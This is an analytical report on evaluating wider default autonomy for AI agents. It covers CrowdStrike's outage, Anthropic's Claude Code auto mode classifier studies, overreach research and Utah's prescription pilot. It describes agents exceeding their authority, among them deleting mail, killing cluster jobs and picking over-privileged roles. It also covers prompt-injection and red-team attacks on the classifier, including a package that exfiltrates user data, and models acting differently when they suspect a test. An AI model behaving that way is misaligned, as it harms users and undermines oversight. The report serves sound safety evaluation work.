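Microsoft's records show how well staged releases detect common problems. In the two earliest rings, 35% of the Office rollouts that Xia and colleagues examined had a significant change in a guardrail metric, and in 79% of those cases the change was detectable within three days. Some of these changes may have occurred by chance, since each rollout had several metrics. The 79% figure excludes problems that had not appeared by the end of the week, so it provides little evidence about slow or rare harms.

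### What missing users can reveal

Engineers also check whether each group is the expected size. If a company assigns 20,000 users evenly but receives data from 10,000 in one group and 9,500 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 3,000 experiments. According to Xia and colleagues, such a mismatch typically invalidates the results. Either the assignment was not random or the company is losing data from one group.

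When the feature being tested is an agent, the missing users could be the ones who suffered the most harm. An agent that crashed the computer or deleted its own logs would send no report, so its group would look safer than it was. If serious harm occurs once per 10,000 sessions, 500 missing users could easily have suffered more of it than everyone else in the experiment combined. The developer should find out what happened to the missing users before comparing the groups.

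The check works best when it counts users rather than sessions. Wider default autonomy may change how often people use the agent, so session counts could differ even in a sound experiment.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program itself in stages, starting with its own employees and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

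CrowdStrike did not release in stages the updates that told its program which threats to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that it released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each to all customers at once. The company had not treated them as code because they contained only configuration information.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new detection feature that was defined as having 21 inputs, when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had tested the feature extensively, including a stress test in March. But every test used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first several updates that used the feature worked for the same reason.

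On July 19, an update used the 21st field for the first time. An automated validator approved it because the validator was also designed for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike relied on that approval, the March test and the earlier successes, and did not test the update in the part of the program that would read it. Computers that received the update tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected about 8.5 million devices by then. Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed, which at first had to be repaired by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines running the software to be online again.

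If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now tests each update individually and releases it to successive groups of machines, with a waiting period for each. Customers can delay or refuse updates. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the software can now also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to a safe mode.

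The company had a reason to hurry, because customers lack protection against the newest threats until they receive an update. An agent developer may face the same pressure when an attacker finds a way past its classifier. Still, Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a system that puts configuration changes through the same stages as code. Agent developers should do the same, since a few new lines in a classifier's instructions can change what the agent is allowed to do as much as new code can.

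### Which of an agent's harms a staged release can catch

A staged release would probably have contained the CrowdStrike error because the crashes were quick, visible and frequent. Harms with these properties let a company detect a problem while few people have the change. The harm should also be reversible, because otherwise the first users suffer lasting harm in order to protect everyone else. An agent's most serious harms often lack several of these properties.

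| Harm | Quick | Visible | Frequent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The loss is immediate | Only when someone looks for the data | Usually rare | If a backup exists |
| Message to the wrong person | Yes | To the recipient, but perhaps not the sender | Usually rare | No |
| Leaked password | The leak is immediate, but misuse may come months later | Often not | Usually rare | The user can change the password, but cannot undo any misuse |
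| Slow damage, such as flaws building up in a program | No | Only when something breaks | Possibly common | At growing cost |

Automatic rollback is much less useful for these harms than for a slow web page. Turning off the feature flag restores the permission prompts but not the deleted files. Google calculates the harm done by a canary from the share of requests that fail, and notes that this analysis does not cover "incidents, such as a data leak". Releasing a change to only 5% of users reduces the number of people whose secrets might leak, but it does not reduce the harm to each person affected.

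A staged release is still worth doing, because it can catch a classifier that blocks half of all commands or lets an agent delete files in one session in ten. The developer can also change the product so that more harms meet the conditions. An inbox agent could keep deleted mail for 30 days and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. Users could then reverse more of its mistakes, and the developer could count how often they restored a message or canceled a reply. These corrections could serve as an early measure of serious harm, as hospitalizations did in the asthma trials, but only if the same faults cause both the corrections and the serious harm.

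### Learning from users who did not agree

Advocates of staged release argue that companies can learn more from small, reversible releases than from laboratory tests. Xia and colleagues say it may be impossible to test modern software fully in a laboratory, because people use it on so many devices and networks. CrowdStrike's tests missed its error, although it was a simple one, and Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw on a test inbox did not reveal what it would do to her real one.

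Critics can object that the people exposed never agreed to take part. Microsoft's outside volunteers had asked to try unfinished features, but the production ring consists of ordinary users. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong folder during a test may not have known about the test, and someone who receives a private message by mistake may not use the product at all.

A company can reply that releasing the change to everyone at once would expose even more people without their agreement. That is a good argument for staging a change the company already has strong reasons to think is safe, but it does not justify trying a change on anyone when its safety is in doubt.

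Relying only on volunteers would solve much of the consent problem, but volunteers may watch an agent more closely than other people do, or give it different work. A developer can also copy real requests to the new version and discard its answers, which Google describes as a way to test a service without affecting users. For an agent, the developer could run a classifier silently while people still answered the permission prompts, and compare its decisions with theirs. This would not expose anyone to the classifier's mistakes, but it could not show how people behave once the prompts are gone.

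In a staged release, some users have to try the new default first. The developer could start with actions that users can undo, tell those users about the test, and let them opt out with one click. It could limit permanent deletion and outgoing mail to users who had explicitly agreed, though the results would be less representative.

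## The evidence behind Claude Code's change of default

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic introduced the mode to one group at a time. It offered Team customers a research preview in March 2026 and made auto mode generally available in July, but users still had to turn it on. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default and published results from four studies, concluding that it "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure.

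### What changed on August 14

From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). The prompts remained the default for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, though they could opt in to auto mode. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change, and they had about seven weeks from the announcement. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), auto mode became the default for interactive sessions through cloud providers on September 25 and on every plan on September 28.

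An administrator can still make manual approval an organization's default or remove auto mode entirely. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company can also temporarily turn auto mode off from its own servers, in which case sessions start with approval prompts again.

Under manual approval, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review those edits through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. This keeps the agent's arguments, and any hostile text it has read, from influencing the decision.

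A user can override some blocks by asking for that specific action. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. "Force-push this branch" authorizes it, but "clean up the repo" does not. Other blocks, such as the one on sending secrets outside the organization, apply no matter what the user asks.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This limits an agent that keeps trying new ways to reach a forbidden result. It also gives the hardest decisions to someone who may not have seen a prompt for hours.

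### Anthropic's case against the prompts

Anthropic argues that permission prompts protected users much less than they seemed to. Users rejected only 3% of them, but 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. They may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, so the gap does not measure attention to safety. Still, it suggests that people will object when a request seems worth their time.

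Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Few of these rules were narrow. Anthropic counts 5% that allowed any command and another 43% that let the agent run code in languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

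The new default moved users who had only written permissive rules to auto mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so these users regained a check they had removed. The default did not change the quarter of sessions that began with all checks off, because users had chosen that mode. The benefit to these users depends on how many accept the one-time offer to switch, which Anthropic has not reported.

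Anthropic also cites benefits to users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. It also reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). But those customers chose to adopt it, so they might have been more productive anyway.

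Anthropic describes in detail three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the second, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. These cases show that the classifier can prevent serious damage, but to show how often it does, Anthropic would also have to count the dangerous actions the classifier let through.

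Figures from a customer, the technology company Gusto, are ambiguous too. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But in Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Planted commands

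The most direct comparison was a seeded-hazard test, in which investigators plant a dangerous action to see whether a person or a system stops it. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

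| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The classifier was clearly better on these commands, letting through only 13% as many as the testers did (95% confidence interval about 11% to 15%). That interval assumes 1,053 independent cases, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands there were. If the vendor reused a small set, the classifier was judging the same few commands repeatedly, and its 89% is less certain than the number of cases suggests.

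The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers had nothing at stake. They were not working on their own projects, and some may have correctly assumed that the study would not let them destroy anything. People whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. Having something at stake would reverse the result only if it led real users to stop more than 89% of such commands, over six times the testers' rate.

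A more important limitation is that the planted commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps toward what the user wants. In March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped while working for the company's employees. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

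In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Blatantly dangerous commands are probably a poor test of how well the classifier judges consent.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March, so it may now miss fewer of these actions. The March test also cannot show how users would have done on the same cases. Anthropic found some of the 52 because an employee refused the action, so people had already caught those.

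How much a classifier misses depends partly on how many false alarms its developer will accept. Claude Code's classifier begins with a quick filter that missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocks, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The tester study measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

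Even a perfectly realistic set of test commands would not give the rate of harm in ordinary use, because that rate also depends on how many dangerous actions the agent proposes. The testers let through 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier, so the classifier would lose its advantage if the new default led agents to propose 7.8 times as many dangerous actions. If real users stop half of such commands, about 4.5 times as many would be enough. Neither increase seems likely if people give Claude the same work, but they may give it longer and more ambitious tasks when they no longer have to approve each step.

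The classifier also doesn't check every command. A user's narrow rules, such as permission to run one test script, still apply in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a rule can allow a destructive option without the classifier checking it.

Anthropic does not claim that the classifier is better than a careful reviewer. In March, it called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

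### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded each session on Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

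These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even when the two modes are equally safe. The numbers below are invented, except the percentages in the last row.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

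The safety systems might flag auto mode sessions more often because those sessions run longer and contain more actions. The bias could also go the other way, if the systems flagged proportionally fewer harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's announcement does not give the total number of sessions in each mode or the share that the systems flagged, so readers cannot correct for the bias. It also omits the number of graded sessions, which is needed to calculate a confidence interval.

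Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. This could make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, and some people who like auto mode switch to manual approval for such work. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, a larger share of manual sessions than auto mode sessions will involve production systems. Serious harm could then be more common in manual sessions even if the approval prompts work well.

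Using a model as the grader is a smaller concern. Random grading errors tend to make differences look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the gap. A consistent bias could have created it, for instance if the grader could tell which mode was in use and judged the same action differently as a result. Anthropic does not report hiding the mode from the grader or comparing its grades with human reviewers' grades.

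The analysis is still useful because it covers work with real consequences and its weaknesses differ from those of the tester study. If auto mode had been causing far more serious harm than manual approval, the comparison would probably have shown some sign of it. But it is weak evidence for any particular figure, including Anthropic's statement that serious unintended harm appeared "more than twice as often" under manual approval.

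### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic brought in two outside companies to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

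Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure is probably slightly too low, because Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%). The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix individual failures. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo had designed the attacks to defeat the classifier.

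The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. It prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

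If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same trick. If all ten always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. The right bound is between 0.4% and 4%, and it applies only to attacks like these. Trajectory had optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would optimize against auto mode itself.

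The test provides even less evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If Trajectory made 720 attempts against each of the three models, that is about two successes in 2,160, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance.

Trajectory's results for a competitor are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer on. However, that reviewer is different from Claude Code's and was protecting a more vulnerable model. OpenAI had also released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

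Anthropic doesn't describe a group of people answering permission prompts in either company's test, so the tests don't show whether auto mode resists attacks better than manual approval does. In the announcement, Anthropic also mentions red-teaming by its staff, but gives no results that compare the classifier with human reviewers. Its claim about "every measure" therefore depends on the tester study and the flagged sessions.

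### Simon Willison's response

Willison, the software developer who had reproduced Summer Yue's account of her deleted emails, responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". He also noted that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the planted commands.

Willison worries less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, and he wanted "more independent confirmation" of Anthropic's results on it. He described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a third-party software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, but the program that supposedly fetches them sends the user's data to the attacker.

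The example shows a limit of the design. The classifier can read the command that starts the program, but the harmful part is in code that the agent neither wrote nor displayed. Anthropic's rules restrict running code from untrusted sources, but programmers constantly use outside packages, and a rule strict enough to stop every such attack would also block much ordinary work. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, which is the principle behind a sandbox.

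Other researchers have since begun looking for failures in auto mode, including in *Ajar* (2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (2026).

### From code to other work

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organizations. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it states that the published data are specific to Claude Code.

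The apps expose users to different risks. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* describes an app to which users hand over whole tasks, and *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes how Claude opens websites and works in them. Programmers can undo many mistakes through version control, but users often can't undo an agent's form submission.

The testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous shell commands, which can be long and hard to read. People might catch a much larger share of dangerous actions when the prompt shows a plain-English message and its recipient's name. Removing the prompt would then take away more protection than the tester study suggests.

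The classifier's task could also be harder with email. In Claude Code, it treats only the working directory and the project's own repositories as trusted by default, so it can treat most other destinations as suspect. Email has no such boundary, because nearly every useful message goes to somebody else. A classifier would have to judge whether a particular client should receive a particular attachment, and none of the four studies measures how well it does that.

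Trajectory's injection test is the most relevant of the four because it included browser tasks. But Trajectory used its own browser tools, without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its browser extension, so the test is weak evidence of how the finished apps would perform.

Some of the satisfied customers in Vorwerck's article make an exception for communication. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

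## Study designs for testing a wider default

Anthropic relied on planted commands and on users who had chosen their own mode to compare its classifier with permission prompts. Developers can also use other designs. The table lists five, starting with the one that is least informative about a change of default.

| Design | What goes in | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logs of past sessions | Whether the classifier would have blocked each logged action | What the agent would have done after a block |
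| Shadow running | Live tasks, in which the agent proposes and a person acts | How often the proposal matches what the person did | How people behave once the agent acts alone |
| Seeded-hazard test | Dangerous actions that investigators plant | The share that a person or a classifier stops | How often agents propose such actions |
| Comparison of chosen modes | Real sessions from users who picked a mode | The rate of harm in each mode | Whether the mode or the type of user caused the difference |
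| Randomized default | Real sessions from users who received a default by chance | The effect of the default on harm | Very rare harms, and the behavior of later models |

The first three designs do not expose anyone to the wider default, so a developer can use them to reject a poor classifier before it handles real mail.

### Replay and shadow running

In a replay, the developer feeds old logs to the new classifier and compares its decisions with a reference, such as experts' judgments of the same actions. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes replays for agents that map disasters from satellite images. Public archives of past emergencies hold the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. An agent can redo the work at no risk to anyone, and investigators can compare its maps with the analysts' maps.

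They also recommend repeating each task, because an agent may handle the same request differently each time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. Only one of the twelve benchmarks they reviewed used repeated runs.

A log records only the path the old agent took, so it cannot show what the agent would have tried instead if the new classifier had blocked the fifth action. Logs can also mislead about what happened. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with coding agents. About 1% of file changes were requested but never succeeded, so a log of requests would include changes that did not happen. The paper estimates that 23.4% of editing episodes ended with no independent check after the last edit, which makes an agent's own report of success poor evidence that the edits worked. When one session reused a file from another,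 the median gap between the sessions was 8.8 days. A mistake may therefore cause trouble more than a week after the session that produced it.

In shadow running, an inbox agent might record for a month what it would do with each message while the owner handles the mail as usual. The owner should not see the agent's proposals, since agreement might then show only that the owner followed them. Investigators also need to grade the disagreements by severity, because an agent that matches the owner on 990 of 1,000 messages is not reliable if it would have permanently deleted the other ten.

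Angelidis and colleagues found no published replay or shadow study of an agent in their own field.

### Planted hazards and the overreach agents produce themselves

Anthropic's tester study used clearly dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a subtler test, in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, beginning with inbox and calendar tasks. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. These seven resemble real overreach more closely than clearly dangerous commands do, because each has a plausible excuse. But seven in 18 is far more than anyone would see in ordinary use, and people who keep finding problems may stay more alert than people who have not seen one for weeks.

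A seeded-hazard test also does not measure how often agents propose harmful actions. If an agent proposes a harmful deletion in one session in 1,000 and the safeguard stops 89% of them, about 1.1 harmful deletions per 10,000 sessions get through.

Simulated tasks provide some evidence about the missing number. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. In the paper's opening example, a woman asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and finds that it has already archived and deleted some. In every task, the agent could do the job without overstepping, nothing blocked it from overstepping, and it could ask a simulated user for guidance.

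Each task ran with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

In the study's matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained a malicious injection (17.6%), so a developer that tests only for prompt injection could miss the more common problem. The study also found that 36.6% of the overreach came in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. A test that counts only damage would miss this overreach, but many users would object to an agent that tidied their mail without permission, so the developer could count it separately.

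Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization on one of them. This estimate applies only to tasks like the ones they tested. They built every task around a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. On the other hand, they looked only for the overreach they had defined for each task, and a five-minute limit ruled out long jobs.

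Scale can also matter. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue's real inbox was much bigger than her test inbox, and that the agent appears to have lost her instruction to wait for approval when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. A test with a small simulated mailbox would miss that failure.

### Randomizing the default

For the inbox agent, the developer could take people who have never changed a permission setting and randomly assign each a default. In one group, the agent acts under a classifier; in the other, it asks before each action. Everyone can still change the setting. After six months, the developer compares the groups' rates of serious harms per 10,000 sessions. None of the four studies Anthropic published assigned the default this way.

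Suppose that 60% of people in the classifier group end up using the agent autonomously, compared with 20% in the prompt group. The developer should compare everyone who received one default with everyone who received the other, whatever they did afterwards. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Comparing people by the mode they used would lose the benefit of randomization, because they chose those modes themselves.

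If the classifier group has 2.0 serious harms per 10,000 sessions and the prompt group has 1.6, changing the default adds 0.4 per 10,000 sessions across the whole user base. But the default changed the behavior of only 40% of people (60% minus 20%). If all the extra harm fell on them, their rate rose by 1.0 per 10,000 sessions (0.4 divided by 40%). The invented figures below show how this could happen.

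| Type of user | Share of users | Harms per 10,000 sessions, prompts as default | Harms per 10,000 sessions, classifier as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses autonomy under either default | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps whichever default is set | 40% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Uses prompts under either default | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Nobody can sort individual users into these rows, since each person experiences only one default. The division recovers the average effect on the second row under several assumptions:

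- The default affects harm only by changing which mode people use. This would fail if the notice about the classifier led people to back up their mail, even those who then switched to prompts.
- Nobody does the reverse of the default, choosing autonomy only when the product starts with prompts.
- One person's default does not affect another person's harm. A shared mailbox would break this assumption.
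- People stick to one mode, and the default does not change how many sessions they run. If the wider default doubled the number of sessions, harm per session could stay level while harm per person doubled.

The developer should report the change in harm both overall and among people who keep the default. In this example, harm rises by 25% overall, which would meet a margin of 1.3 in a large enough study, but it rises by 50% among those who keep the default. The fewer people keep the default, the easier it is for the overall result to meet the margin.

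Protecting the people who keep the default takes a larger study. Ruling out a 30% increase in their rate of harm, from 2.0 to 2.6, means ruling out an increase in the overall rate from 1.6 to 1.84. By the formula for noninferiority studies, that requires about 2,150 harms instead of 611, or over 13 million sessions instead of about 4 million. A smaller developer could still run the experiment by measuring more frequent outcomes, such as messages that users restore from the trash, if it had evidence that these rise and fall with serious harm.

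### Why volunteers are a poor guide

The first row of the table represents volunteers, the people who would turn on autonomy themselves. Before the change, they would average 1.0 harms per 10,000 sessions, while the people still using prompts would average 1.75. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that autonomy cuts harm by 43%, even though making it the default raises harm by half among the people who keep it.

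The volunteers' rate is accurate, but the new default does not affect volunteers. They may have safer work, keep better backups or understand better which tasks suit an agent. They also know which mode they are in, whereas someone who missed the notice may still expect the agent to ask before acting. The bias could also run the other way if volunteers give the agent riskier jobs than other people would. Adjusting for experience or type of work helps only as far as the developer has recorded the relevant differences.

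The same problem arises when agents choose whether to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may have kept them within bounds, or they may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to recognize. In the second case, requiring every agent to ask would help less than the gap suggests.

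### Grading harm and registering the plan

People who grade the severity of harm should not know which default applied, but a permission prompt in the log would reveal it. The developer can remove the prompts and classifier messages and show graders only the user's request and the mailbox before and after the session. After grading, graders can guess each session's group. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding failed.

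A model can screen sessions first, but its verdicts can't be final. In 10,000 sessions with two serious harms, a model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions raises about 100 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and the person and the model agreed on whether there was overreach in 97 of them. That accuracy is adequate when a fifth of runs contain overreach, but far too low for harms this rare. People would have to confirm every flagged session and read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harms the model missed.

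The developer should register its plan publicly before assigning the first user. The plan would name the outcome, the margin, the number of harms needed, the length of follow-up, the treatment of missing users and the exact versions of the model and classifier. Choices like these can change the result. Khan and K S's raw estimate of the share of editing episodes that ended unverified, for example, ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% across four versions of their counting program. They reported the range, but without a registered plan, a developer with a product to release could publish only the version that looked best.

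### Threats particular to AI agents

If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose a model considers in 96% of 1,000 runs that it might be in an evaluation. This wouldn't prove that it acted differently, but a developer who wanted to rely only on the other runs would have 40. Even if none of those 40 showed harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%.

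Investigators who write the dangerous command themselves avoid part of this problem, because the result does not depend on what the agent does. But the classifier is also a model and might respond to signs of a test. A randomized default is the least vulnerable design, because the mail and the users are real.

**Changing the model.** A developer may replace the model halfway through a six-month study. If both groups switch on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the result averages two agents, one of which users no longer have. Results can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. A result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, classifier and harness.

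Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 users, and each safeguard performs as it did in the tester study. If people must approve the resulting action, about 136 refuse and 864 let it through. The classifier would let through only 110 on average, but it would probably make nearly the same decision for every user, so most attacks would succeed against nobody and a few would succeed against almost everyone. An attacker can keep looking for one that works, and when it does, no user sees a suspicious prompt that might lead them to report it.

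As with Trajectory's injection scenarios, the developer should base its confidence intervals on the number of different attacks, not the number of sessions. Even a large randomized study could miss a blind spot that no attacker had found yet.

**Copying other agents.** If one agent cuts a corner and nobody objects, other agents that see the result might do the same. If inbox agents picked up careless deletion this way, which is uncertain, a trial that gave the wider default to 5% of users would understate the harm, because those agents would meet each other far less often than after a full release. Assigning whole companies to one default or the other would capture more of the effect but leave fewer independent units to compare.

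A study of a wider default should last at least six months, because some problems develop over repeated use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, gives these problems a separate stage. Users may supervise less than they once did, and an agent may carry authority granted for one purpose into another. A one-week study would miss both. Attention to prompts also fades, as Anthropic's testers showed, so a short study could favor the prompts while a longer one could favor the classifier. The developer should therefore report results for the first and sixth months separately, as well as the total.

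### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing a staged reduction in human review of prescription renewals by an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. It can't start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or renew controlled substances.

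The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

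Those patient counts are the only numerical thresholds for moving on. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score that Doctronic must reach. By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 patients would rule out only a serious-error rate above 1.2%, and finding none in all 1,250 would rule out a rate above 0.24%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. It describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases, far fewer than the agreement requires. The state can approve written changes to the plan, so the terms may have changed.

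In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers called 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

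The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because the review procedure could only raise it. A second physician could overturn the first physician's objections, but nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were judging decisions the AI had already made, which may have influenced them. The state has since begun an independent review.

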